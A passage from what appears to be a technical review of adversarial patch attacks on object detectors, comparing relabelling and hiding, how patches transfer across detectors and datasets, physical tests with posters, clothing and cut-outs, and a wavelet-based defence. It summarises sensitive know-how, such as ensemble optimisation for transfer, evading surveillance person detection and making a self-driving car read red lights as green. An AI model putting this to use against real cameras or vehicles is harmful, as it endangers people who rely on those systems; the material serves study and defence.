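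They filmed the car through a 90-degree range of angles and tested three losses. The patches and the definitions of success differ between the two columns.

| Loss | Patches against "car": no car reported (%) | Patches against the group: no car, bus or truck reported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Objectness | 40 | 44.28 |
| Class score | 41.3 | 35.17 |
| Both multiplied | 80 | 72 |

With the combined loss, the attack on all three labels succeeded in 72% of frames, only 8 percentage points below the easier attack on "car" alone. Most of the wrong labels were now "cake", "boat", "person" and "traffic light". So an attack can give a car a label that has little to do with cars, at least when the attacker doesn't mind which one.

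It's harder to say how much the group loss helped, because Hoory and colleagues don't report how often the original patches produced "bus" or "truck". If that happened in a tenth of the frames, the original patches would score about 70% on the stricter measure, and the group loss would have made almost no difference. If it happened in half of them, the improvement would be large.

The objectness row also shows how noisy these figures are. An objectness score is the same whichever class the attacker targets, so summing it over three labels only changes its weight relative to the smoothness term. A stricter definition of success should then have lowered the success rate or left it unchanged, but the rate rose by about 4 points. The 6-point drop for the class-score loss may not mean much either.

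Whether a label is harmless depends on the system that uses it. Hoory and colleagues counted the label "bus" as a failure, while Shapira and colleagues aimed to produce it.

### Relabelling compared with hiding

*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a single patch designed to hide a stop sign under light of one colour and make the detector report a traffic light instead under another. An attack counts as a success only if the detector still finds the stop sign without coloured light. The table gives success rates in percent for digital images and for a printed patch outdoors.

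| Detector | Traffic light, digital | Hidden, digital | Traffic light, printed | Hidden, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 91.8 | 95.6 | 60.2 | 98.9 |
| YOLOv5 | 75.4 | 91.2 | 58.8 | 96.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 85.1 | 90.6 | 69.2 | 96.1 |

Hiding objects worked better than relabelling them on every detector, and printing widened the gap. Relabelling lost between 16 and 32 points outdoors, while hiding lost none. Similarly, most of the stop signs on the road in 2018 went undetected instead of being detected as people or balls, as the attack intended. A slightly inaccurate printed pattern can still keep a detector from recognising a stop sign, but making the detector report one particular other class takes more precision.

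The comparison is flawed because each goal had its own light colour, and one colour may have suited the patch better. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop outdoors partly to the difference between real coloured light and the colours they had simulated. They tried only one target label in this test, and the newest of the three detectors dates from 2020.

*On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) gives a possible reason why hiding should be easier. For a detector trained on COCO, "background" covers everything that the dataset doesn't label, so it takes up a large part of the space of possible images. A disturbed object is therefore more likely to be classified as background than as any one named class. The paper also predicts that relabelling works better when the detector already gives the intended label a higher probability.

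### Distance in appearance and distance in meaning

That second prediction has some direct evidence. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) used the detector's own scores to choose each object's target label, taking either the wrong label with the highest score or the one with the lowest. They tested both choices on the same images, with the same limit on how far each pixel could change. Unlike the patch studies, they varied the label and kept the rest fixed. However, their success rates don't carry over to patches, because they spread the changes over the whole image.

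Most objects took on the target label when it was the most likely of the wrong labels, but fewer than 80% did when it was the least likely. In both cases, nearly all objects lost their correct label.

Mean average precision (mAP) gives the opposite ranking. For YOLOv3 on COCO, it was 5.43 with the most likely label and 0.76 with the least likely. It was also lower with the least likely label in the other five tests. But mAP doesn't measure how often the detector reports the chosen label, so these figures alone don't show that unlikely labels make stronger attacks.

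A detector's scores reflect what it has learned about appearance and surroundings, which isn't the same as what the labels mean. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) proposes choosing target labels by meaning, using language models and vision-language models to measure how similar two classes are. It treats the most similar label as the easiest target and the least similar as the hardest. An advantage is that the choice doesn't depend on the model under attack, so different models can be tested on the same pairs of classes.

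It is less certain how much similarity helps. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports attacks on 12 recent models that take both images and text, including GPT-5.5. Each attack tried to make a model describe one picture as if it were another. On all 12 models, the two pictures were slightly more similar in successful attacks than in failed ones. The paper doesn't claim that similarity caused the success, and these models aren't object detectors.

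Classes that look alike often have similar meanings, as cars and trucks do, so an attacker can easily change one label to the other, but the change may not matter. Traffic lights are an exception, because red and green lights look much alike but call for opposite actions from a driver.

Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, attacked this pair with patches placed below the lights, using YOLOv7 and YOLOv8. They chose relabelling over hiding because a self-driving car with a stored map of traffic lights can notice that one is missing. False lights in odd places also look implausible, whereas a light in the right place with the wrong colour passes both checks.

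In digital images, the patches made by Pavlitska and colleagues caused the detector to label red lights as green on all four datasets. The dataset with only four classes was the easiest to attack, which they suggest may be because it has so few classes. A patch meant to turn red arrows into green arrows also made the detector misclassify other green arrows, because the arrow symbols look so alike. An attacker may find it easy to change a label to a similar one but hard to get the exact label intended.

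Some patches that changed an object's label digitally again only hid the object once printed. One patch, made with an extra loss term to keep the box in the right place, worked digitally, but on a real mobile traffic light it only suppressed the red-light detection and produced no green one. The detector could also detect a patch with green areas as a green light, so Pavlitska and colleagues added a penalty for green pixels to reduce this.

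They then tested patches on a self-driving research car, whose software combines detections from several frames and cameras with a map. When more than one light applied to the car, attacking one of them had no effect. At junctions with a single light, the patch barely lowered the system's confidence under a bright sky. Under cloud, it sometimes made the system classify a red light as green, and the car drove on without slowing. Closer to the light, the system began to detect red again, at times switching between red and green so that the car alternated between keeping its speed and braking hard. Within 2 metres it always detected red, but by then the car could no longer stop before the line.

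Pavlitska and colleagues judged the printed patches by eye and give no overall success rate. Recent work on relabelling hasn't compared many target labels for one victim class, so there is no ranking of labels for current detectors. The existing evidence suggests that a label close in appearance is somewhat easier to produce, although "person" worked better than "sports ball" on a stop sign, which suggests that closeness is hard to judge by eye. Closeness in meaning is a poor guide to the consequences. Red and green lights are very close in meaning, but confusing them affected the research car's driving more than mistaking a car for a truck probably would.

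## Transfer to other detectors and datasets

Most of the patches described so far attacked the same detector that researchers had used to make them. An attacker rarely has the weights of the detector behind a real camera, so the patch has to work on a detector that was not used to make it, and it may not. If the attacker instead makes a new patch for the new detector, a different class may be the easiest to hide. Many studies measure whether patches transfer, nearly all of them with people as the victim class, but hardly any measure whether the ranking of classes stays the same across detectors.

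### Why a patch works on a detector it wasn't made for

Suppose an attacker has detector A and wants to fool detector B, with attack losses $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$. At every step, the optimiser changes the patch $\delta$ by a small amount, scaled by $\eta$, in the direction that lowers $\ell_A$ fastest. To a first approximation, the loss on B then changes by

$$\Delta \ell_B \approx -\eta\, \nabla_\delta \ell_A \cdot \nabla_\delta \ell_B$$

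The step helps against B if the two gradients point in similar directions, so the same colour change lowers both detectors' scores. If the gradients are at right angles, the step does not change B's score.

Gradients are more likely to agree when the detectors have learned similar features, which is more likely if they were trained on the same photographs. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* cites an earlier experiment in which attacks transferred better between detectors whose training data overlapped more. Most of the detectors in this section were trained on COCO, so the results probably overstate how well a patch would work on a detector that a company trained on its own footage.

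Detectors can also share training practices. All 28 detectors in the same study seemed sensitive to a plain grey patch of exactly half brightness, perhaps because training software uses this grey to pad images and fill gaps between them. If so, grey control patches do some of their harm through their colour as well as by covering the object.

Differences in how detectors score boxes can also hinder transfer. A patch that lowers the objectness scores in Faster R-CNN's first stage may leave a one-stage detector's "person" score high enough for a detection.

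Finally, the detectors may have different sets of labels. Many older detectors convert a raw score $z_c$ for each class into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

A patch that hides a person by raising the score of another class may fail on a detector that lacks that class. Thys and colleagues expected this problem with a patch that came to look like a teddy bear. For example, if a patch gives "teddy bear" a raw score of 6, "person" 4 and everything else 0 on a detector with COCO's 80 classes, the softmax probability of "person" is 0.10. With the same raw scores but only Pascal VOC's 20 classes, which don't include "teddy bear", that probability rises to 0.74 and the detector finds the person again. A real VOC detector would have different raw scores. The problem should matter less for patches made on newer detectors that score every class separately.

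A missing label is worse for relabelling and false-detection attacks, because no patch can make a detector output a class it doesn't have. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this in *ShapeShifter*, where they ask why a safety system would need to detect sports balls.

### Person patches on older detectors

Wu and colleagues made person patches on several detectors and tested each patch on all of them. The table gives AP for people on COCO. Of the two Faster R-CNN versions, R50-C4 detects objects from features at a single resolution, and R50-FPN uses features at several resolutions.

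| Patch made on | R50-C4 | R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| R50-C4 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| R50-FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| Three detectors | 21.1 | 24.2 | 13.4 | 29.8 |

The YOLOv2 patch transferred well to both versions of Faster R-CNN, lowering their scores from about 80 to about 21. The two Faster R-CNN patches left YOLOv3 at 40.2 and 57.6. The R50-C4 patch lowered YOLOv3's score by only 8 points more than a grey patch did.

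Wu and colleagues conclude that YOLO patches transfer to Faster R-CNN but not the reverse. That is too broad, since the R50-FPN patch cut YOLOv2's AP to 22.6, less than half its AP with a grey patch. Patches trained on R50-C4 transferred poorly, and YOLOv3 was hard to attack with transferred patches, so transfer from R50-C4 to YOLOv3 appears to be the weakest. R50-FPN uses features at several resolutions, which may force a patch trained on it to work at more than one scale and could explain why it was the better source.

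The patch trained on YOLOv2 also beat the patches trained on R50-C4 and R50-FPN, each on its own detector. As with the bus and horse patches, this could not happen on the training images if optimisation were perfect. So it may be easier to optimise a good patch on YOLOv2, and a poor transfer result may reflect a weak patch as much as a difference between detectors.

A patch isn't guaranteed to transfer even between detectors with the same design. Wu and colleagues retrained the detectors from scratch. The YOLOv3 patch reduced the original YOLOv3 to 17.8 but the retrained one only to 36.1, although the retrained detector was less accurate before the attack. The YOLOv2 patch worked better on the retrained YOLOv3, reducing it to 25.7. The YOLOv3 patch had apparently exploited details of the original detector's training run.

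### Optimising against several detectors

An obvious remedy is to attack several detectors at once. Wu and colleagues extended their loss to a sum over detectors $j$ as well as candidate boxes $i$:

$$L_{ens} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, x} \sum_{j} \sum_{i} \max\{S_i^{(j)} + 1,\, 0\}^2$$

where $S_i^{(j)}$ is the score of box $i$ on detector $j$, and $\theta$ is the random transformation. A colour change that helps against only one detector now competes with changes that help against all of them.

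The last row of the table shows a patch made on an ensemble of YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and a retrained R50-FPN. It was better than the Faster R-CNN patches on both YOLO models. But even though the ensemble included YOLOv3, its patch left that model at 29.8, while the patch made on YOLOv2 alone left it at 18.1. The two patches tied at 21.1 on R50-C4, which wasn't in the ensemble.

One possible reason is that the loss sums over boxes instead of averaging, so detectors with more boxes or higher scores have more influence on it. Another is that some detectors are poor choices for training a patch. When Wu and colleagues continued optimising their YOLOv2 patch on R50-FPN, AP rose from 21.5 to 24.2 on R50-FPN itself and from 18.1 to 31.6 on YOLOv3.

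Ensemble patches were also the most effective in Wu and colleagues' tests on photographs from two other datasets, VOC and INRIA. More recent methods also use ensembles. *BadPatch* averages the gradients from 11 detectors and reports a stronger attack than two earlier ensemble methods, one of which used only YOLOv3 and YOLOv4. *Improving Transferability of Physical Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors Through Multi-Model Optimization* (2024) combines one-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors, on the grounds that differences in design, training data and detection strategy make attacks specific to one model.

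### New photographs and new training data

"Transfer to another dataset" can mean testing a patch on different photographs with the same detector. It can also mean testing the patch against a detector trained on different photographs, perhaps with different labels, which is usually a harder test.

With people as the victim class, Wu and colleagues tested patches made on COCO on photographs from VOC and INRIA, first using Faster R-CNN models trained on COCO. They then repeated the INRIA test with models trained on VOC. AP fell sharply in every test, and the VOC-trained models were easier to fool than the COCO-trained ones. So a detector with a different training set isn't always safer, at least when both sets contain many people.

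The dataset used to make the patch can also affect transfer between detectors. Wu and colleagues printed a patch trained on INRIA that worked well on YOLOv2, but it worked less well on other detectors than that result would suggest. The patch may have overfitted to YOLOv2's response to INRIA's images, which are few and fairly uniform.

The ranking of attacks can stay the same when only the images change. *BadPatch* compared four methods of making person patches on four sets of images, and their order by success rate was the same on every set. The ranking changed more with the choice of measure. T-SEA had the lowest success rate on all four sets, but on INRIA, MPII and COCO only BadPatch left a lower AP.

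Liu and colleagues tested the harder kind of dataset transfer with DPatch. They used COCO to make a patch without a target label, then tested it on detectors trained on VOC, across all 20 VOC classes. The values are mAP.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.10 | 65.70 |
| Made with COCO | 28.00 | 24.34 |
| Made with VOC | 2.90 | 0.00 |

The 0.00 is an error, because the results for the 20 classes average 3.4. The COCO patch still cut each detector's mAP by well over half, but it was much weaker than the VOC patch. One possible cause is that its optimiser exploited some of the 60 COCO classes that VOC lacks, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

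Changing the detector but keeping the VOC training data barely weakened the attack. A patch made on YOLO with the target label "person" reduced Faster R-CNN to 1.72 mAP. A patch made on Faster R-CNN reduced YOLO to 0.02 mAP, lower than the 1.85 achieved by a patch made on YOLO itself. In these experiments, shared training data mattered more than shared architecture. However, Lee and Kolter found DPatch far weaker when restricted to valid colours, so the near-perfect transfer may not apply to printed patches.

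*Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018) tested four two-stage and four one-stage detectors and found the opposite, that attacks barely transferred between the two types. Its patches sat in the background beside the objects. They were meant to be imperceptible, so they could disturb an unfamiliar detector much less than DPatch's impossible colours could.

### The target label can affect transfer

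Chen and colleagues used one Faster R-CNN model to make their altered stop signs, then tested seven other models on the same 15 indoor photographs of each sign. All the detectors were trained on COCO. The table gives the number of photographs in which each detector still found a stop sign, so a lower number means a better attack. The top row shows the model used to make the signs.

| Detector | Person | Sports ball | No target label |
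|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN Inception-V2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| SSD MobileNet-V2 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| SSD Inception-V2 | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| R-FCN ResNet-101 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN ResNet-50 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN ResNet-101 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN Inception-ResNet-V2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Faster R-CNN NASNet | 14 | 15 | 15 |

The seven unfamiliar detectors still detected the stop sign in 57% of tests with the person sign, 71% with the ball sign and 97% with the sign that had no target label. The last sign serves as a rough control. Six of the seven detectors found it in every photograph, so distance and angle alone don't explain why they missed the other two.

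The person sign did best even though Chen and colleagues constrained it to look more like a real stop sign than the other two. A target label may help because the optimiser has to add features of that class, and other detectors may recognise some of the same features. Without a label, the optimiser only has to move the sign across the nearest class boundary in one detector, and the sign made this way was classified as "clock". Chen and colleagues explain the poor transfer more generally, saying that attacks built up over many small steps tend to fit the original model too closely.

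The table counts missed stop signs, but a detector that missed one did not necessarily report a person or a ball instead. In APRICOT, too, patches rarely produced the chosen label on detectors other than the one they were made for. With only one strong sign per label, the results don't show that "person" transfers better in general.

Architectural similarity to the source model poorly predicts which detectors the signs fool. One of the two most easily fooled detectors, Faster R-CNN Inception-ResNet-V2, is related to the source model. But SSD Inception-V2, which has the same feature-extracting network as the source, still found the person sign in 11 photographs. The signs also had little effect on the three other Faster R-CNN models, though these share the source's two-stage design and training data.

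### Current detectors

*BadPatch* tests some of the newer detectors. The method alters an ordinary picture with an image generator, so that the patch still looks natural. The table gives success rates in percent for hiding people on INRIA, with a detection threshold of 0.5. DETR and RT-DETR are transformer detectors.

| Patch made on | YOLOv3 | YOLOv10s | YOLOv12s | Faster R-CNN | DETR | RT-DETR |
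|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 16.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 17.3 | 34.4 | 16.5 |
| Starting picture | 29.7 | 16.0 | 17.4 | 23.3 | 33.6 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv3 | 70.4 | 26.6 | 26.8 | 29.3 | 38.6 | 44.9 |
| YOLOv10s | 35.3 | 66.1 | 27.2 | 28.9 | 40.3 | 45.0 |
| YOLOv12s | 44.0 | 47.7 | 63.7 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 42.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.7 | 28.8 | 24.8 | 38.5 | 43.7 | 45.5 |
| DETR | 64.2 | 41.2 | 31.8 | 37.0 | 46.5 | 52.0 |
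| RT-DETR | 36.9 | 26.7 | 23.5 | 27.1 | 37.9 | 56.3 |

An attacker with access to a detector's weights could hide people from YOLOv10s and YOLOv12s almost as often as from YOLOv3. The success rate usually fell by more than half when the attacker did not have the weights. The patch made for YOLOv10s hid only 27.2% of people from YOLOv12s, about 10 percentage points more than the unaltered starting picture did.

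The controls matter most for DETR, which missed 34.4% of people behind a plain grey patch. The patch trained against YOLOv12s was less effective on DETR than the grey one, and even the patch trained against DETR itself raised the miss rate only 12 percentage points above the grey baseline.

As a source, though, DETR was the best of the 11 detectors. Its patch succeeded 51% of the time on average on the other ten, compared with 34% for RT-DETR's. *Network transferability* also found RT-DETR a poor source in a larger experiment, with ten person patches from each of 28 detectors. Patches from the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models transferred best, and larger models were usually better sources than smaller ones of the same type. Patches from RT-DETR, YOLO-NAS and the two smallest YOLOv8 models transferred worst. Results were similar on INRIA and COCO. But the losses differed between some detector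 types, which could explain part of the difference between sources.

Transfer depends heavily on the method too. *BadPatch* reports success rates of 61.1% on YOLOv10s and 62.1% on YOLOv12s for a T-SEA patch made on YOLOv4-tiny. BadPatch's own patch, also made on YOLOv4-tiny, reached only 27.8% and 21.0%. But Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found almost no transfer with T-SEA in *AdvSerial*. They used six older methods, including T-SEA, to make person patches on YOLOv2, and tested them on the smallest versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12. The detectors still found at least 92% of people in every case. The two studies used different source detectors and different test images, and either difference could explain the conflict.

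Huang and colleagues' own patch left recall at 63.8% on YOLOv8, 67.1% on YOLOv10 and 92.4% on YOLOv12. In a separate comparison, patches made on Deformable DETR, a later variant of DETR, had success rates of about 74% on YOLO models, but patches made on YOLO models reached only 16 to 62% on Deformable DETR. Their results for Faster R-CNN are inconsistent. One table lists 79.2% for a patch made on YOLOv2, but no YOLO patch exceeds 29.9% in the comparison of all detectors.

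TriPatch, the method in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, also attacks only people. Its loss lowers confidence, shifts the boxes and disrupts non-maximum suppression. On INRIA, it reduced mAP to 0.89% on YOLOv2 and 28.40% on Faster R-CNN, counting each detector's results on clean images as 100%. These figures don't measure transfer, because each patch was made on the same detector it attacked.

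The transfer results are ambiguous because the table's headings put the attacked detectors in the rows, while the accompanying text puts them in the columns. On INRIA, the values for transfer between YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN are 1.15 in one direction and 44.25 in the other. Depending on whether the headings or the text are correct, either YOLOv2 patches transfer very well to Faster R-CNN, as Wu and colleagues' results would suggest, or they transfer poorly and Faster R-CNN patches transfer very well to YOLOv2. On COCO, the two values are 11.23 and 13.96, so the direction makes little difference under either reading.

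The averages are the same under either reading. Across the table's eight detectors, mAP on INRIA averages 10.4 when the patch attacks its own source and 16.4 when it attacks another detector. On COCO the averages are 3.8 and 10.5. Average mAP is therefore 6 or 7 points higher after transfer, a far smaller gap than in *BadPatch*. The paper describes the attack as stronger on INRIA, but mAP is lower on COCO. Some of the apparent strength on COCO could come from the patch hiding part of the object, since the paper has no control patches and *Network transferability* found that plain noise did much more harm on COCO than on INRIA.

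Other recent studies also found some transfer. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, patterns for hiding people lowered AP across different YOLO models by an average of 37% relative to unoptimised patterns of the same kind. They also had some effect in front of new backgrounds. The person patches in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* stayed effective on YOLOv8, YOLO11 and RT-DETR2. Sometimes the detector still drew one box on the person's head and another over the patch and lower body, which counts as a failed attack under that study's strict rule.

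Patches made for a different task have little effect on detectors. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) placed patches that weren't optimised for detection into COCO images and measured mAP over all classes. YOLOv11's mAP fell from 45.66 to 41.51, and YOLOv8, v9 and v10 lost between 3 and 4.4 points. Much of that loss could come from the patches covering part of the image. Adding natural noise to the patched images lowered YOLOv11's mAP to 25.54, but the noise alone may have caused most of the extra loss.

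### Whether the ranking of classes transfers

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) reports a rare test of several victim classes on several detectors. They made patches on Faster R-CNN for four objects and measured how much each patch lowered each detector's confidence in that object. The table gives the reductions in percent for digital patches. YOLOv11 didn't detect the car even without a patch.

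| Tested on | Potted plant | Car | Stop sign | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 18.0 | 15.4 | 28.5 | 59.6 |
| SSD | 13.4 | 39.2 | 45.8 | 100 |
| RetinaNet | 16.1 | 0 | 5.2 | 100 |
| YOLOv3 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 22.9 |
| YOLOv11 | 40.8 | – | 38.3 | 100 |

The cup was the easiest object to attack on Faster R-CNN and on three of the other four detectors, but the order of the other objects changed. The car was the hardest object on Faster R-CNN, yet the same car patch removed it completely from YOLOv3's output. When Biton and colleagues made patches on YOLOv3 by another method, the cup was again the easiest object on that detector, but on only two of the other four.

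So a class that is very easy on one detector may be a reasonable choice on another, while smaller differences between classes mean little. Even that is uncertain, because Biton and colleagues tested only one object of each class and didn't use an unoptimised patch as a control. A cup may lose more confidence than a car simply because the patch covers part of it.

The ranking also changed with how they made the patch. When they optimised the pattern by projecting it onto the real object, the car went from the hardest object on Faster R-CNN to joint easiest with the cup, and the stop sign became the hardest.

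Differences between classes are more consistent across detectors when each detector gets its own patch. Zhu and colleagues found that people were the hardest class to hide on all three of their detectors, and that "car" was the easiest label to produce. In Na and colleagues' work on shop goods, labels that were weak on one detector tended to be weak on the other. These results suggest that some differences between classes come from the objects or the training photographs. They don't show that a patch for an easy class will transfer well, since each detector had its own patches.

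Beyond these few tests, almost all the evidence is about people. The main exception among recent driving studies, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), used trucks as the victim class in its simulated scenes because flat, rectangular patches fit their rear and side panels. This practical reason doesn't show whether trucks are easier to hide than cars.

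People may also be an unusually favourable class for transfer. COCO contains far more people than most other objects, so different detectors have had more chance to learn the same features for "person" than for "bus" or "stop sign". If patches transfer because detectors share features, patches for rarer classes should transfer less well, and a ranking of classes measured on one detector could change on another even if every detector recognised all the classes equally well. Testing this would require making patches for several classes with the same method on several detectors, then trying every patch on every detector and on a control.

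## People in front of surveillance cameras

Nearly all the transfer evidence concerns people because researchers chose to attack person detectors, mainly out of concern about the consequences of missing a person. Thys and colleagues imagined an intruder holding a cardboard patch towards a building's surveillance camera, and they interpreted recall as the share of alarms that would still go off. The intruder benefits directly from the attack and can carry the patch, whereas someone attacking a stop sign has to leave the patch on the sign.

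Researchers also chose people partly for convenience. The upright pedestrians in the INRIA Person dataset look much like the people a surveillance camera records, and they make it easy to place the patch consistently. Later researchers often kept the class, the dataset and even the detector to compare their patches with earlier ones. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* uses YOLOv2, a detector from 2016, for that reason.

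None of this is evidence that people are easier to hide than other objects. Comparisons between classes disagree. People were the easiest of three classes to hide for Wu and colleagues, the hardest of eight for Zhu and colleagues, and in the middle of 24 when the patch sat beside the object. Nguyen and colleagues give reasons to expect people to be harder to hide from real cameras. Bodies bend and distort the pattern, people move, and a surveillance system may film them with several cameras that differ in resolution and angle.

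### Posters, clothes and paper dolls

Wu and colleagues tested how well patches that work digitally still work when printed and photographed. They printed ten patterns as posters and photographed each one at 15 locations, from two distances and with the poster at two heights. That makes 600 photographs, and the other 30 in their set of 630 are presumably controls without a poster. They then printed eight designs on clothing and photographed a person wearing each one at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances, for a total of 360 photographs including controls.

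Each photograph was scored as a full success, a partial success or a failure. The optimised posters beat controls such as a plain white sheet. All the patches were weaker in print than in the digital tests, but the digital results were a good guide to which patches would do well in print.

The best clothing, sweatshirts with a pattern made on YOLOv2, succeeded about 50% of the time against YOLOv2 and did not transfer well to other detectors. Each design appears in only about 40 photographs, so the 50% rate has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way. The true uncertainty is larger, because the photographs share a few locations and don't cover a range of wearers.

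The detectors also ranked differently against posters and clothing. FCOS, a one-stage detector that scores how close each point is to an object's centre, was the easiest to fool with posters but resisted the clothing well. Wu and colleagues suggest that the printed shirts looked more like the ordinary clothes in FCOS's training photographs. A result for a person holding a poster therefore may not apply to the same person in a printed shirt, even with the same detector.

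To find out why patches lose strength, Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls". They printed 20 COCO photographs and the patches separately, laid the patches on the photographs and took pictures of the result. The people in these pictures had the same poses as in the digital test, yet the patches did only slightly better than the posters. The researchers attribute most of the loss to the camera's processing, pixelation and compression. However, the test doesn't fully separate the camera's effects from the printer's, since both the patches and the photographs were printed.

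Clothing with a pattern over the whole garment has since worked much better. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* reanalysed videos of actors in two such outfits, using 192 frames of each. Faster R-CNN's AP for people was 0.23 with one outfit and 5.94 with the other. Both outfits were designed to fool Faster R-CNN, and the test included no ordinary patterned clothing as a control. Still, the results show that an attack can keep much of its strength on camera.

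Most of these tests put the camera at about the person's height, but surveillance cameras usually point down. In *AdvSerial*, Huang and colleagues designed patterned clothing for high-mounted cameras and report a physical success rate of 74.8% against YOLOv5. So a steep view doesn't in itself protect a detector, although it distorts the pattern and hides part of it.

### A physical test that others can repeat

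Two printed patches are hard to compare fairly because the person never stands the same way twice and the light changes. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches* removes most of this variation. The researchers worked in a laboratory with controlled lighting and showed the patches one after another on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down. For each patch, they averaged the detector's highest score per frame across all frames. They used a black screen and random noise as controls.

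Their own patches consist of small areas of uniform colour, which should survive better than fine detail when the patch appears small in the image. The table gives AP for people in their digital tests on INRIA. They made all the optimised patches on YOLOv2. The labels n and x refer to the smallest and largest versions of YOLOv5.

| Detector | Random patch | Thys and colleagues' patch | Best cluster patch on YOLOv2 |
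|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 92.23 | 24.97 | 16.28 |
| YOLOv5n | 91.89 | 34.55 | 33.91 |
| YOLOv5x | 88.40 | 80.65 | 77.83 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.54 | 72.55 | 71.11 |
| DETR | 77.68 | 51.22 | 50.61 |

The new patch leads the 2019 one by almost 9 points on YOLOv2 but by less than 3 on each of the other detectors shown. Part of the lead on YOLOv2 could be luck, since the researchers tried 36 different numbers of colour areas, along with other settings, and reported two of the patches.

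In front of the camera, the cluster patches usually beat the 2019 patch. All the optimised patches tended to become less effective with distance. There were large exceptions, with sudden jumps from one distance to the next. The study presents these scores only as graphs, so there is no overall rate to compare with Wu and colleagues' 50%. With real people, the patches failed in most of the tests that shifted or rotated them. Physical transfer to other detectors was "not good enough to be reported", although digital transfer to some of them had looked strong.

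The cut-outs also became harder to detect at a distance without any patch, so a raw success rate would overstate the patch's effect there.

### One patch from thousands of viewpoints

*AdvScene* (May 2026) deals with that problem directly. It rebuilds a real place as a three-dimensional model from photographs, attaches one fixed patch to an object in the model, and renders the scene from many viewpoints. Nine properties of the view, such as distance, height and camera tilt, each take 91 values with three variants of random noise, which makes 2,457 views per scene. The researchers render the same views without the patch and subtract:

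$$\text{attack gain} = \text{failure rate with the patch} - \text{failure rate without it}$$

If a detector misses an object in 50% of distant views with a patch and in 30% without one, the attack gain is 20 percentage points.

To check the method, the researchers stuck printed patches on seven real objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each. They compared the patches' success rates in these photographs with those from AdvScene's renderings and from a flat overlay, the method most digital tests use, which warps the patch and pastes it onto the image. The table gives the success rates in percent.

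| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | AdvScene | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57 | 58.55 | 50.02 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22 | 31.71 | 57.66 |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19 | 0.00 | 59.85 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71 | 63.74 | 44.47 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96 | 53.40 | 47.19 |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.89 | 61.63 | 55.60 |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70 | 42.17 | 13.89 |
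| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.24 | 34.79 | 8.33 |
| All | All | 45.26 | 45.96 | 51.72 |

The overall rates make both methods look more accurate than they are, because errors in different rows cancel out. Across the eight rows, the average error is about 6 points for AdvScene and 19 for the overlay. The overlay's worst error is for close, oblique views, where it predicted a success rate of about 60% but the real patch almost never worked. Beyond 3 metres, where surveillance cameras usually operate, even AdvScene overestimates the attack's success rate by 15 to 17 points.

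This check used an image classifier and a chosen target label, so it doesn't show how accurately AdvScene predicts whether a detector will miss an object. The researchers did run hiding attacks on YOLOv8 and RT-DETR in the rendered scenes. The attack gain shrank as the view moved away from the one used to make the patch, and the two detectors were sensitive to different changes in view.

AdvScene also attacked signs and household objects, not people. People turn and bend, and a scene with fixed objects doesn't capture that movement. But most published results for people come from flat patches overlaid on INRIA images, so the same kind of error could affect them. A test like AdvScene's with human figures would measure how much.

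### A defence that blurs busy patterns

Adversarial patches usually contain stronger contrasts than ordinary clothing, and the spectral-decomposition defence (April 2026) looks for those contrasts. A wavelet transform splits the image into layers of detail, from fine to coarse, and records where each detail lies. The defence marks every place where the detail is too strong:

$$M = \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} \{\text{pixels where } F_i > 2^{\,i-1}\theta\}$$

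$F_i$ is the smoothed strength of the detail in layer $i$, and $\theta$ is a threshold that the researchers set to 0.17. The threshold doubles from one layer to the next because the transform amplifies coarser detail. The defence blurs the marked area $M$ before passing the image to the detector. It makes four versions of the image, using zero, one, two and three layers, then runs the detector on each and merges the results. It needs several versions because a pattern that is coarse on a nearby person is fine on a distant one.

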